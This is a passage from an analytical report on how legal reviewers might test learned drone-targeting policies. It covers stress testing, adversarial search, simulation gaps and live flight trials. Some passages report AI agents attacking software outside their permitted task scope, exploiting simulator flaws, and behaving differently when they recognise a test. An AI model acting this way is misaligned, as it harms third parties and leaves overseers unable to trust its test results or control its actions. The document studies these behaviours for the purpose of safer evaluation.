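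Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that the resulting evidence cannot support broad claims about AI agents in command and control. Such practices work only if testers can describe the range of possible behaviour well enough to draw a representative sample. They think testers can still support narrower claims, for example about a defined set of missions or about how much behaviour varies from run to run, and that the evidence should have an expiry date and a named owner. This advice also applies to the drones, though the researchers were not writing about such weapons. For example, testers might be able to claim with 95 per cent confidence that, in simulated towns of the tested types, this version of the policy strikes something other than a radar in fewer than 1 in 10,000 attacks. The claim would expire when engineers retrain the policy or the enemy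 changes how it powers its radars.

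## Searching for unexpected strategies in simulation

To find out whether any situation makes the radar drones behave unlawfully, testers can use the result of each simulated attack to choose the next, moving towards situations in which the drones came closer to breaking a rule. Aviation researchers have found failures this way that random sampling missed. But they first had to tell the computer what counted as a failure, which is a problem when the aim is to find behaviour that nobody foresaw.

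### How a guided search works

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes how engineers test a black box, a system whose workings are unknown or too complex to reason about. Researchers have proved some properties of small neural networks by analysing their weights, but large networks are generally too big for that, so testers can only vary the inputs and watch what happens.

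Testers put the system in a simulator and control the disturbances, meaning whatever can vary around it, such as wind or the movements of other vehicles. They also write down a safety property, a statement that some bad event will never happen. Any run in which the event happens is a failure, and one failure shows that the system lacks the property.

Testers can then search for any sequence of disturbances that causes a failure (falsification), search for the most likely one, and estimate the probability of failure. A weapons reviewer could use all three results, since the first shows that a fault exists and the other two help in judging how much it matters.

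To avoid relying on chance, testers add a cost function, which measures how close each run came to failing. Suppose the rule is that no drone may strike a hospital. In one run a drone passes 40 metres from the hospital without striking it, and in another it passes two kilometres away. The search concentrates on variations of the first run, perhaps with a stronger wind or a later start.

### Adaptive stress testing

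In adaptive stress testing, a second learner does the searching. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, use reinforcement learning, the method that trained the drones, to find failures in an existing system. Applied to the drones, this would leave their policy fixed and train an adversary that controls their surroundings. At each step of a simulated attack the adversary picks a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a lorry turning into the street. Its score has three parts:

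- At each step before the end, it receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it picked. This is a negative number, and a larger one for less likely disturbances.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends without a failure, it loses points equal to the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failing.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so with a large enough bonus the adversary learns first to cause a failure and then to find the most probable way of causing it. Suppose the bonus is 100 and the failure is a strike on a hospital. A run that needs two unusual disturbances, each with a probability of 1 in 10, scores 100 − 2.3 − 2.3 = 95.4. If one of them has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the run scores 90.8. If the nearest drone misses the hospital by 300 metres, the run scores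 about −300.

The probabilities matter because testers can nearly always produce some failure. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment. No self-driving car could avoid that collision, so engineers learn little from it.

Many simulators do not reveal their internal state, but the adversary can still search for failures by choosing seeds, the numbers that determine what a simulator's random number generator produces. It then needs only the disturbance's probability, the miss distance and whether a failure occurred. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) uses seeds for the same aircraft problem because the simulator is too complicated to control directly. Seeds would suit a weapons review because a manufacturer could supply a working program without its source code, and anyone with the program, the simulator and the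 list of seeds could replay a failure exactly.

Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which keeps a branching record of the choices it has tried. Each run follows branches that have scored well, with some preference for those seldom tried. The algorithm then adds a new choice, plays the rest of the run at random and uses the final score to update every choice along the way.

### Near-collisions between aircraft

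Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it. They defined a near-collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. With two aircraft, they searched 100 starting situations, using 2,000 runs for each, and found near-collisions in 18 of them. With three aircraft and 1,000 runs for each situation, they found near-collisions in 25 of 100 situations. In a separate comparison on a laptop, they found none by random sampling with the same computing time.

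The 18 per cent is not a collision rate, because the researchers started from situations likely to lead to near-collisions and the adversary then made them worse. In large sets of simulated encounters, ACAS X had a 17 to 54 per cent lower probability of near-collision than TCAS, the system it was meant to replace. The unsuccessful searches are just as hard to turn into a rate, because Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near-collision was impossible in the other 82 situations or the algorithm had missed it. The rule of three gives no upper bound here, because it assumes that testers drew their runs at random.

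The researchers sorted the two-aircraft failures by hand. In some, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilots took to respond, so obeying the instruction brought them back together. In others, one aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards the other. The researchers considered such manoeuvres even rarer than their model predicted, partly because the simulator did not include the earlier warnings that real pilots receive.

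The most useful result came from the runs with three aircraft. Sometimes all three received conflicting messages about which should climb and which should descend, followed the same instruction, and stayed level with one another. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem, but the search found it without any information about the messages. Testers who search for a defined failure can therefore find a cause that is not in the definition. For the drones, a rule about harm to hospitals could in principle lead testers to the substation.

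Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side with the same seeds and rewarded the adversary for making one fail but not the other. They searched 2,700 starting situations in each direction and found 39 near-collisions that happened only with TCAS, from 22 starting situations. They also found 28 that happened only with ACAS X, from 10 starting situations, even though ACAS X was safer overall.

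This method would suit the drones with the lighter airframe. Besides comparing the old and new versions on a fixed set of scenarios, engineers could have the adversary look for others in which only the new version strikes a substation. It would find one if the simulated towns included a substation that the new airframe could reach and the old one could not.

### From an example to a rate

Once testers know what triggers a failure, they can use importance sampling to estimate how often it will happen. They run many scenarios of the dangerous kind, then weight each failure to correct for this. If p(x) is the probability of scenario x in expected use and q(x) is its probability in the tests, a failure in scenario x has weight p(x)/q(x). The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs.

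Suppose forces expect 1 per cent of their attacks to be in towns with a substation within reach, and the drones strike the substation in a tenth of those attacks. The overall rate is 1 in 1,000, so 1,000 random runs would include one such strike on average. If testers set half of the 1,000 runs in such towns, they will see about 50 strikes. They weight each strike by 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so the estimate is 50 × 0.02/1,000, again 1 in 1,000. But its typical error is about 14 per cent of the true rate, instead of about 100 per cent. Random sampling would need some 53,000 runs to be as accurate.

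The testers can also reuse these runs if their forecast changes. If 20 per cent of attacks turn out to take place in towns with a substation within reach, each strike counts as 0.4 and the estimate rises to 1 in 50. This is useful because wartime forecasts are often wrong. But the testers had to know that substations mattered before they could simulate more of these towns, and no weighting can correct for a kind of town that they never simulated. Importance sampling therefore works best after a search has shown which conditions matter.

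### Training an opponent

Adaptive stress testing favours probable failures, which makes more sense for wind and traffic than for an enemy's choices. It would penalise the simulated adversary for connecting the radars to a hospital's substation if that is rare in ordinary towns, even though crews who had studied the drones might do it. For anything the enemy controls, testers can drop the penalty for unlikely choices and train an opponent to exploit the policy.

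The best-known demonstration comes from the board game Go. KataGo, a program that learned by playing millions of games against itself, plays better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat it, and these won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They won by drawing KataGo into serious blunders that its normal opponents had not provoked, rather than by playing Go well.

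This result supports both sides of the argument over weapons reviews. It supports defenders of testing because it shows that a targeted search can expose a weakness that millions of ordinary games had left in place. But it also shows that a very strong record against ordinary opponents is little evidence of how a system would fare against a determined one. Outside researchers could look for KataGo's weakness because its code was public. Armed forces will not publish the policies that control their drones, so they would have to pay someone to attack those policies before an enemy did.

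Secrecy would give limited protection once the weapon was in use. The attack on KataGo also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn to use it unaided to beat such programs. An enemy might find a simple trick by practising against its own similarly trained drones, then teach it to crews.

Wang and colleagues also found that the core vulnerability persisted in versions of KataGo trained to defend against the attack. If engineers tell a weapons reviewer that they found the substation strategy and trained it away, the reviewer should ask whether anyone has since trained a new opponent against the corrected drones. Replaying the old attack would show only whether the engineers had fixed that version of the problem.

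Go was a favourable case for this kind of search because it can be simulated exactly and everyone agrees on what counts as losing. In a simulated war, the opponent can use only the moves that engineers have given it. If it can switch radars on and off but cannot change their power supply, the search cannot find the strategy of connecting them to a hospital's substation.

### Surprises that appeared in simulation

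Simulations can reveal strategies that their designers did not plan. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) reports an OpenAI experiment in which simulated agents learned to play hide-and-seek. The agents developed as many as six distinct strategies, each of which pressured the other team to find a new one. They received no reward for touching objects. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes, and after another 75 million the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls. The seekers later learned to climb from a ramp onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter, exploiting a quirk of the simulated physics.

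The researchers could see these strategies without first defining a failure because a seeker riding on a box looks strange to anyone watching, unlike a drone hitting a substation. A reviewer who examined the agents after 20 million games would have learned nothing about the ramps, which suggests that testers need to examine the final, fully trained version of a policy.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests general-purpose AI agents, not weapons. In July 2026, an agent it was testing went beyond its task and attempted an attack on people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes the 100 varied simulated scenarios AISI then wrote to find out how common such behaviour was.

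In September 2026, AISI published results of this kind for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model completed attacks on software outside the permitted scope of its task in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The figure was 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra occasionally did so even after AISI rewrote the instructions to state the limits more clearly.

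These numbers are not estimates of how often the model would do this in ordinary use. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) notes that AISI had switched off safeguards that would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. AISI's main reservation was that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. This is less of a worry for the radar drones, whose policy has only ever run in a simulator and has no separate way of behaving outside one. They have other problems outside the simulator because combat differs from simulation.

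Agents can benefit from a simulator's mistakes, as a later exercise shows. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, although AISI had not planted a way in. A misconfiguration had given them a better starting position than AISI intended. A surprising result in a simulator may therefore be due to the agent, the simulator or both. Testers who find that the drones attack substations should check whether this would also shut down real radars, but even if the simulator is wrong, the drones will still have learned to prefer those targets.

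### The definition of failure

According to Corso and colleagues, any such search starts with defining a safety property. They also warn that emergent failures can go undetected in complex systems whose safety properties are not well understood. Defining the property was easy for ACAS X, because everyone agrees that aircraft should not come within 500 feet of each other, but it is much harder for a weapon whose purpose is to destroy things.

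The designers of the radar drones did write a rule, the penalty for striking a protected site, which testers could use as the safety property. The adversary would then search for gusts and sensor errors that push a drone into a protected building, and might find some. However much computing time it had, it would never report the substation strategy, because that strategy breaks no rule in the simulator.

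| Rule that the adversary tries to break | Would it expose the attack on the substation? | Would it expose the wait for a civilian convoy? |
|---|---|---|
| No drone strikes a hospital, school or home | No | No |
| No drone detonates more than 150 metres from a radar | Yes | No |
| No drone detonates within 50 metres of a civilian vehicle | Only if traffic happens to be near the substation | Yes |
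| No attack harms more civilians than a direct attack on the radars would | Yes, if the simulator includes the hospital's power supply | Yes, if the simulator models injuries to people nearby |

The second rule is easy to search with because its margin shows the adversary how close each run came to a violation. The margin is 150 metres minus the drone's distance from the nearest radar when it detonates, so a detonation 140 metres away has a margin of 10, and one at a substation four kilometres away has a margin of −3,850. A rule that the hospital must keep its power doesn't show how close a run came, because the power is either on or off. Lee and colleagues allow for this by giving every run without a violation the same large penalty, but warn that a good measure of distance can greatly speed up the search. A suitable measure here would be the distance between the drones and the substation,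 but only someone who already suspected the substation would think to use it.

The last rule in the table is the most promising, because it describes a legal concern without specifying the means. Testers could apply it with the side-by-side method used to compare ACAS X with TCAS. The baseline would be a simple program that sends each drone straight at the nearest radar, and the adversary would look for towns in which the learned policy harms many more civilians than the baseline does. Nobody would have to think of substations or convoys beforehand. But someone would have to build a simulator that calculates direct and indirect civilian harm, which the drones' designers did not do.

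Such a rule could flag runs for a lawyer but could not determine whether they were lawful, because the law gives no formula for judging proportionality. Counting casualties would also miss some violations. If the drones always struck after the convoy had passed, nobody would be hurt, but Article 51 of Additional Protocol I forbids using the movements of civilians to shield military operations.

The general-purpose agents show how much depends on the definition. OpenAI built its own test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. It based the test on a different incident, in which its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target in 48 per cent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. On AISI's test, Astra did worse than Sol. The tests differed in many ways, so the figures are not directly comparable, but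 anyone who relied on OpenAI's test alone would have concluded that Astra, the newer model, had stopped exceeding its limits.

Both organizations were looking for a kind of failure that had already happened. AISI called information from earlier incidents a valuable tool, but said that finding failures no earlier model had shown was "an urgent and open technical question". Governments keep most weapons incidents secret, so weapons reviewers have fewer to learn from, and a new strategy may well first appear in combat.

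### Looking without a definition

Testers can also search for any new behaviour and have people judge whether it is a problem. In novelty search, the adversary earns points for making the system do something unlike anything it has done before. Testers describe each run by a few measurements, and the program compares them with an archive of earlier runs. If the run differs enough from the most similar ones in the archive, the program adds it.

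For the drones, testers might record the first object struck, the time before the first strike and the number of drones lost. The substation strategy would enter the archive early, because it differs from an attack on the radars in two of these three measurements. Waiting for a convoy would show up as an unusually long time before the first strike. A lawyer could then review the archive, which would contain about one example of each kind of behaviour, however common or rare.

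The method still depends on what testers measure. If they don't measure whether the hospital loses power, two substation attacks that differ only in that respect would look identical. Adding measurements helps, but the archive grows quickly. With ten possible values each, three measurements allow up to 1,000 entries, which an evaluator could watch in about 83 hours at five minutes each. Six measurements allow up to a million. Most entries would be odd but harmless, and a tired evaluator might overlook the one that mattered.

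Clustering reduces the work by sorting ordinary test runs into groups of similar behaviour. Lee and colleagues grouped their near-collisions by hand and mention software that can do it. Suppose software sorts 30,000 runs of the drones into 40 groups and an evaluator watches five runs from each. This takes about 17 hours, compared with 2,500 hours for all the runs, and would almost certainly reveal a habit that occurs in half of them. It would probably miss a habit that occurs in only three runs. If those three were in a group of 750, the evaluator would have a 2 per cent chance of watching one of them. Grouping can also obscure causes, since Lee and colleagues could rarely attribute a near-collision to a single factor.

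Human review still matters most, because somebody has to recognize that a behaviour is a problem. After the July incident, AISI combined automated scanning with expert reading of all 122 runs and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, spread across 10 runs. The reviewers had an alert to start from and knew roughly what to look for. AISI also reads transcripts from its published tests of AI capabilities to catch agents that cheat, and says that, as far as it knows, none has cheated without being caught. That assurance covers only cheating that reviewers can recognize.

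People who review drones have less evidence. An agent's transcript often includes its reasoning in words, and Astra sometimes noted in its transcripts that a reply it had treated as permission was probably automated. A drone's evaluators have to infer from its flight path and point of impact why it chose that target at that moment.

Testers can reuse a run's random seed to replay it with one thing changed. If they remove the substation and the drones attack the radars instead, the drones had preferred the substation. If they remove the lorries and the drones circle until their time runs out, the drones had been waiting for the lorries. Software could run this test without anyone first suspecting a particular object, by removing each object in turn and listing those whose absence changed the attack. For a town of 200 objects and a simulator that plays an attack in 1.2 seconds, that would take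 four minutes per run. The list would show that civilian traffic affects when the drones strike, and a lawyer who saw it would have good reason to ask why.

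## Differences between simulation and combat

Testers who remove the lorries from a simulated town learn how the drones respond to simulated lorries, but they still have to judge whether the drones would respond the same way to real ones. Engineers call the difference between a system's behaviour in simulation and in the real world the sim-to-real gap. The ICRC warned in 2019 that simulations generally cannot reproduce the real environment, even for simple tasks, and that checking a simulation's accuracy can become an endless problem.

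### Where a simulation can be wrong

A simulator calculates flight from estimates of weight, drag and engine response, and small errors in these can matter a great deal. *BVR Sim* (2026) reports an experiment in which a policy learned air combat in a simulated F-16 and then, without retraining, flew four other simulated aircraft against a rule-based opponent. The policy issues high-level commands, which a separate controller turns into movements of the aircraft. The policy won 45.5 per cent of its fights when each aircraft had a controller tuned to it, but only 13.2 per cent when every aircraft used the F-16's settings. Only summary figures could be recovered from this older experiment, and all of it took place in simulation. But the drop suggests how much a weapon's performance could suffer if its real airframe handles differently from the modelled one.

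Sensors are another source of error. A simulator holds the exact position of every object, and engineers decide how much of that information the policy receives. A real seeker picks up reflections and interference, and sometimes nothing at all. Jamming can also cut communications, and six drones that coordinate by radio may behave very differently when each has only its own view of the town.

The simulated enemy follows rules programmers wrote or tactics it learned in the same simulator, whereas real crews move their radars, switch them off and study the drones. Simulated civilians may be even cruder, or missing, just as the simulation in the radar case left out the hospital's electricity.

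Engineers soon notice errors in a simulation's physics because drones miss or crash, but they get no such warning about errors in its model of civilians unless someone looks for civilian harm.

### Strategies that depend on the simulator's errors

If the real radars have backup generators that the simulator doesn't model, cutting the mains would shut them down for a few seconds at most. The substation strategy would then have earned its reward only because of a flaw in the simulator. The drones would still favor substations in the field, because they learned to in simulation. A strike would cut the hospital's mains power and gain the attacker almost nothing, so it would be harder to justify than it was in simulation.

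A behaviour that a weapon learns because of a flaw in its simulation disappears in combat only if it is impossible without the flaw. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents could ride on top of a box because of a quirk in the simulated physics, so a real robot could not do the same.

The opposite error is possible in a simulator without civilian traffic. Suppose that the simulated crews stop firing only to reload, and that the drones learn to strike during the pause. Testers would see well-timed strikes on radars and would probably approve of the tactic. Real crews also stop firing when civilian vehicles pass, so in a real town the drones would strike while a bus was passing the radar. Neither random sampling nor the guided searches described earlier could expose this, because the simulator has no civilian vehicles.

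This second error matters more for legal review. A strategy that exploits a flaw in the simulator shows up in the test log, so a reviewer can question it. If the reviewer is wrong about its effects in the field, the result is some unnecessary retraining. But the log shows nothing unusual when a strategy becomes harmful only in the field. The reviewer's best protection is to ask what the simulator omits. The law lists the people and objects it protects, and an engineer could mark in an afternoon which of them the simulator represents.

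Such omissions are harder to spot when a weapon is tested in the same simulator used to train it. The ICRC notes that a simulation's design can bias both the algorithm trained in it and the test results. A second simulator built by a different team would help, although both teams might well leave out the same things, just as separately written programs often fail on the same inputs.

### From AlphaDogfight to real aircraft

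The best-documented case of engineers following a learned combat strategy from simulation into real flight began with a contest run for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the simulator that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built for the contest, in which eight teams' programs flew F-16s against one another at close range. In the final event, in August 2020, a program from a small company, Heron Systems, beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4. It then won all five of its fights against an experienced F-16 pilot, who flew in a virtual-reality headset.

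DeMay and colleagues attribute Heron's success against the other programs to "aggressive and highly accurate forward gun attacks". According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*, the program turned straight towards its opponent, fired, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Human pilots in training are not normally allowed to come within 500 feet of each other or face off directly.

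Two features of the simulation help to explain the tactic. The program always had exact information about both aircraft, which DeMay and colleagues call unrealistic and which never happens in war, according to Aviation Today (2020). The Washington Times (2024) reported that nobody had yet trained the program to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. In real flight, the gun attacks would probably be less accurate without exact information, which would reduce the tactic's advantage. But a program that had not been trained to keep its distance could still fly too close to real aircraft and cause a fatal collision.

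Training rules protect pilots in exercises and are not part of IHL, so breaking them does not make a head-on attack unlawful in war. The case is useful because experts noticed an unfamiliar tactic in simulation. They noticed it partly because it broke a rule that every fighter pilot knows, and no such rule covers substations.

DARPA next put AI agents in the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots aboard who could take back control. The first flights, in December 2022, used simulated adversaries and weapons. The programme's manager reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). DARPA did not list the differences. Shield AI, one of the companies that supplied agents, gives an example in *Autonomy for the World*. Pilots found that the AI closed in too aggressively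 for a gunshot and suggested limiting its closing speed according to the range. Engineers added that limit to the training, and the company says precision and safety improved at once.

Shield AI had required its agents to win more than 90 per cent of simulated fights they began in an attacking position and to lose fewer than 10 per cent of those they began on the defensive. The agent that closed in too fast had presumably met these targets, since it was allowed to fly. The targets measured results, so they did not show whether the agent would win in a way that pilots considered sound.

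The flights continued until September 2023, when an AI-controlled X-62A first fought a crewed F-16. The test teams began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finished with nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights and the Pentagon had not disclosed who won. The teams had trained and tested the AI agents on rules for combat training, the zones in which a weapon is effective, and having a clear line of fire.

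That is probably the closest public parallel to what Copeland wants from a review, because engineers turned rules of conduct into measurable quantities. But they can check most of those rules by measuring distances, heights and angles, and they can't check proportionality that way.

*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports 21 flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. These changes helped the engineers narrow the gap between simulation and flight, but few of the flights can have tested identical software, so a reviewer could not treat them as 21 trials of one weapon. Updates were also fast in a later project, in which Lockheed Martin says its engineers developed and tested them within hours (The Aviationist, *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA*, 2026).

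### Training in many slightly different worlds

That later project, Have Remy, used a technique called domain randomization. Engineers who don't know a real value, such as the exact drag on a drone, choose a range that should contain it. The simulator draws a new value from the range for each episode, and training looks for the policy that scores best on average:

J(θ) = E[J(θ, ξ)]

Here ξ is the set of values drawn for one episode, J(θ, ξ) is the policy's expected score with those values, and E is the average over many draws. A policy that works at every simulated drag value should also work at the real one, if the simulated range includes it.

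According to Aerospace America, Lockheed Martin and students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School spent 2025 training dozens of agents to dodge missiles in simplified, randomized simulations. The best agents moved on to more detailed simulators, and at least five flew the X-62A against simulated missiles in half a dozen flights that autumn. The agents mostly did what the crews expected, but to go left, one banked right and pushed the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats. The participants agreed that the agents had successfully transferred from simulation to flight, although they were not trying to measure how many missiles the agents evaded.

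Domain randomization protects only against errors in the values that engineers thought to vary, and only if the ranges are wide enough. Suppose there are ten such values and each range has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true one. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten ranges do is only 35 per cent.

Randomization can also make an unwanted strategy worse. Suppose the engineers learn that some real radars run on generators, so they randomize the power supply in the simulation. All four radars use mains power in half of the simulated towns and generators in the other half, and the drones cannot tell which. Attacking the radars directly still scores 22 on average. Attacking only the substation now averages 18, with 38 in half the towns and −2 in the rest, so one might expect training to abandon that strategy.

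But the drones can do better by attacking the substation first. If the radars lose power, the drones score 38. If not, the other five drones attack the radars as before, disabling three and using up four more drones, for a score of 30 − 10 = 20. The average is 29, which is higher than the score for a direct attack. Attacking the substation first gives a higher average score whenever more than one town in nine has radars on mains power. The randomized drones would therefore strike substations even in towns where this has no effect on the radars and where the substation may not be a military objective.

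### Real hardware and live trials

Before a weapon flies, engineers can connect its real computer and sensors to a simulator that supplies artificial signals. These hardware-in-the-loop tests reveal problems such as slow processing, which matters because a drone flying at 220 kilometres an hour covers six metres in a tenth of a second. Shield AI uses them between simulation and supervised flight. The town, its people and the enemy are still simulated, so the tests omit anything the simulator doesn't model.

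Live trials usually replace simulated elements with real ones in stages. The X-62A's earlier tests relied more on simulated target information, according to AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*. In April 2026, an AI agent used readings from a real infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 training jet. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that a parallel project tested safety rules that stop an aircraft from exceeding limits set by its users.

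Those limits make trials possible but restrict what the trials can show. Shield AI's rules required a fight to end if an aircraft went below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another. The rules were sensible with people aboard, but they left the agents' behavior near the ground untested.

| Source of error | Domain randomization | Hardware-in-the-loop tests | Live trials |
|---|---|---|---|
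| Physics | Covers errors within the chosen ranges | Reveal delays in the onboard computer | Real flight, within safety limits |
| Sensors | Covers the kinds of noise engineers modelled | Real sensors, artificial signals | Real readings, but only from the test range |
| Enemy | Varies only the tactics in the simulator | Add nothing | Friendly troops play the enemy, under safety rules |
| Civilians | Varies only the civilians in the simulator | Add nothing | Dummies at most, since testers keep people away |
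| Communications | Covers the delays and failures engineers modelled | Real radios, artificial interference | Whatever jamming the range permits |

Simulations and live trials overlap most in testing physics and sensors. Both include civilians only as someone decided to model them or place them on the range, and a live trial adds much less there than one would expect from its realism.

### A drone that did worse at the front

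Armed forces seldom publish figures that allow a comparison between tests and combat, but reports about the HX-2, an attack drone made by the German company Helsing, do allow one. The drone can detect and attack targets by itself, though Helsing says people always make the key decisions. According to Geekweek's *Niemieckie drony HX-2 są do bani*, a Polish article that cites the German outlet Welt, a Ukrainian military document recorded 5 hits in 14 attempts, or 36 per cent. Helsing says the drone hit its targets nearly 100 per cent of the time in trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya.

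With only 14 attempts, the true hit rate could be anywhere from about 13 to 65 per cent. But bad luck cannot explain the difference from the trials. If the drone hit 95 per cent of the time in all conditions, the chance of five or fewer hits in 14 attempts would be about three in a billion. Conditions at the front, or the drones sent there, must have differed from those in the trials.

The reported causes were an unstable video link, limited automatic detection of targets and awkward touchscreen controls. Only a quarter of the HX-2s took off in frontline tests, according to a German defence ministry presentation of November 2025 described in Money.bg's *Най-скъпият германски военен стартъп се провали с гръм и трясък в Украйна*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation. Jamming repeatedly cut the link between drones and operators. The drones also lacked some of the promised AI functions, so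 they may not have been identical to the weapons in the earlier trials.

Helsing rejected the criticism and called the documented results of the first flights encouraging. A German ministry spokeswoman said such trials are meant to let companies test their systems in varied conditions (Interia, *Ukraińcy przetestowali niemiecką broń. Rezygnują z dalszych zamówień*). The drone's reputation may since have recovered, as *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports rising demand among Ukrainian units. In November 2026, two German one-way attack drones passed live-fire trials before planned deliveries (Höller, 2026, *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*).

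None of the reported faults was a learned strategy, so the case provides no direct evidence about emergent behaviour, though it is good evidence that results from test ranges can mislead. Soldiers noticed when drones missed or never left the launcher. They would have been less likely to notice that drones had learned to strike substations, because those drones would have taken off, hit something and silenced the radars.

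The jamming also affects the condition, discussed earlier, that an operator must approve each strike. Near the front, the link that carries the approval may fail during an attack. The reviewer needs to know whether the drone then breaks off or continues alone, and should ask for tests in which engineers cut the link at different points in the attack.

### Rare civilian situations and a deceptive enemy

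The hardest situations to reproduce involve civilians who do something unusual. An ambulance might stop beside a radar to collect wounded crew members, or a family might return at night to search a ruined house. Makers of self-driving cars also need vast mileages to encounter rare events, but they can collect that data on ordinary roads in peacetime. Armies have no equivalent source of data about civilians under attack. The nearest substitute is the record of past wars, and testers could build scenarios from investigations into strikes that killed civilians.

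The enemy will cause some unusual situations. The ICRC says that users of a weapon could assume that an adversary would constantly and deliberately try to trick it. The drones that strike during pauses in firing would be easy to manipulate. After a few attacks, enemy gun crews might notice the pattern and cease fire each time a bus passes, without knowing anything about θ. Using civilians in this way is unlawful, but the attacker would still have its own duties towards the passengers.

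Live trials could test more directly than they usually do whether an enemy can trick drones into attacking civilian vehicles. Testers could ask the troops who play the enemy to attempt this with dummy vehicles instead of defending their radars, and give them several days to learn how. If the troops failed, that would be better evidence that the drones are hard to trick than a trial in which nobody had tried.

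### Systems that recognize a test

Some AI systems can recognize that they are in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, studied this with OpenAI in 2025. During one training run, the share of tests in which the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. The researchers also found evidence that models were less likely to take covert, forbidden actions when they believed they were being tested.

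Recognition at that rate would distort test results only moderately. If a model recognizes 20.6 per cent of its tests and misbehaves only in the others, at a rate of 10 per cent, testers will measure an overall rate of 7.9 per cent. The larger worry is that a model may recognize tests without writing that it does. If it recognized them all, testers would measure no misbehaviour.

This could matter for weapons that rely on large general-purpose models, for example to plan attacks or assign targets to drones. Such models learn from huge amounts of text, including descriptions of tests.

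A narrow policy such as the radar drones' has no concept of a test, but it can still learn to behave differently in tests if engineers train it in two settings with different rewards. Suppose they retrain the drones partly in simulation, where striking a substation is rewarded, and partly on data from a live range, where striking anything other than a radar is heavily penalized. The policy could learn to attack substations except where its sensor readings resemble those from the range. The drones would then pass every live trial, but their behavior in a real town would depend on how closely the sensor readings there resembled the range's. Engineers can avoid this by using the same penalties in both settings. Testers can check for it by comparing the targets the drones choose on the range with those they choose in a simulated copy of it, and later with those recorded in the logs of their first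 real attacks.

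## What international law requires states to test

No general treaty rule obliges states to test a weapon before using it. Lawyers who think states must do so derive the duty from Article 36, the duty to ensure respect for IHL and the duty to take precautions in attack. In 2026 UN experts tried to write a more explicit requirement.

### Whether a determination needs evidence

Article 36 obliges a state to "determine" whether using a new weapon would be unlawful, but lets the state choose the method. On the narrowest reading, a state could meet this obligation by having a lawyer read the manufacturer's brochure and sign an opinion. The 1987 commentary counts against that reading because it records the drafters' hope that states would examine a weapon's legality carefully before adopting it, and infers a duty to set up internal procedures for doing so. Lawand's 2006 guide lists facts that a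 reviewer needs, including how accurate and reliable the targeting mechanism is and whether users can confine the weapon's foreseeable effects to the target. Someone has to measure most of these, but neither the commentary nor the guide binds states.

A better argument for requiring tests is that a reviewer sometimes cannot determine whether a weapon is lawful without them. A 1995 protocol bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, so a reviewer can often judge a laser from its design. But no design document shows that the radar drones are more likely to attack substations, and the only practical way to find out is to watch what they attack. A state that has not done so has assumed, rather than determined, that the drones are lawful. States must also perform their treaties in good faith, which makes it hard to defend signing an opinion while knowing that the evidence is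 missing.

Article 36 applies from the first study of a weapon, when there is nothing to test, so the evidence a state needs depends on the stage. Before training, a reviewer can examine the reward function and the list of permitted actions. By the time of adoption, a fast simulator can run 30,000 attacks in ten hours, so a state has little excuse for relying on the concept of use.

The argument helps more in deciding what testers must record than how many tests they must run. A state that logged only radars silenced, drones lost and protected sites struck has no evidence on the legal question, however many tests it ran. If it kept a good log but stopped after 1,000 tests, nothing in Article 36 would show that it needed 3,000.

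### Precautions in attack and the duty to ensure respect

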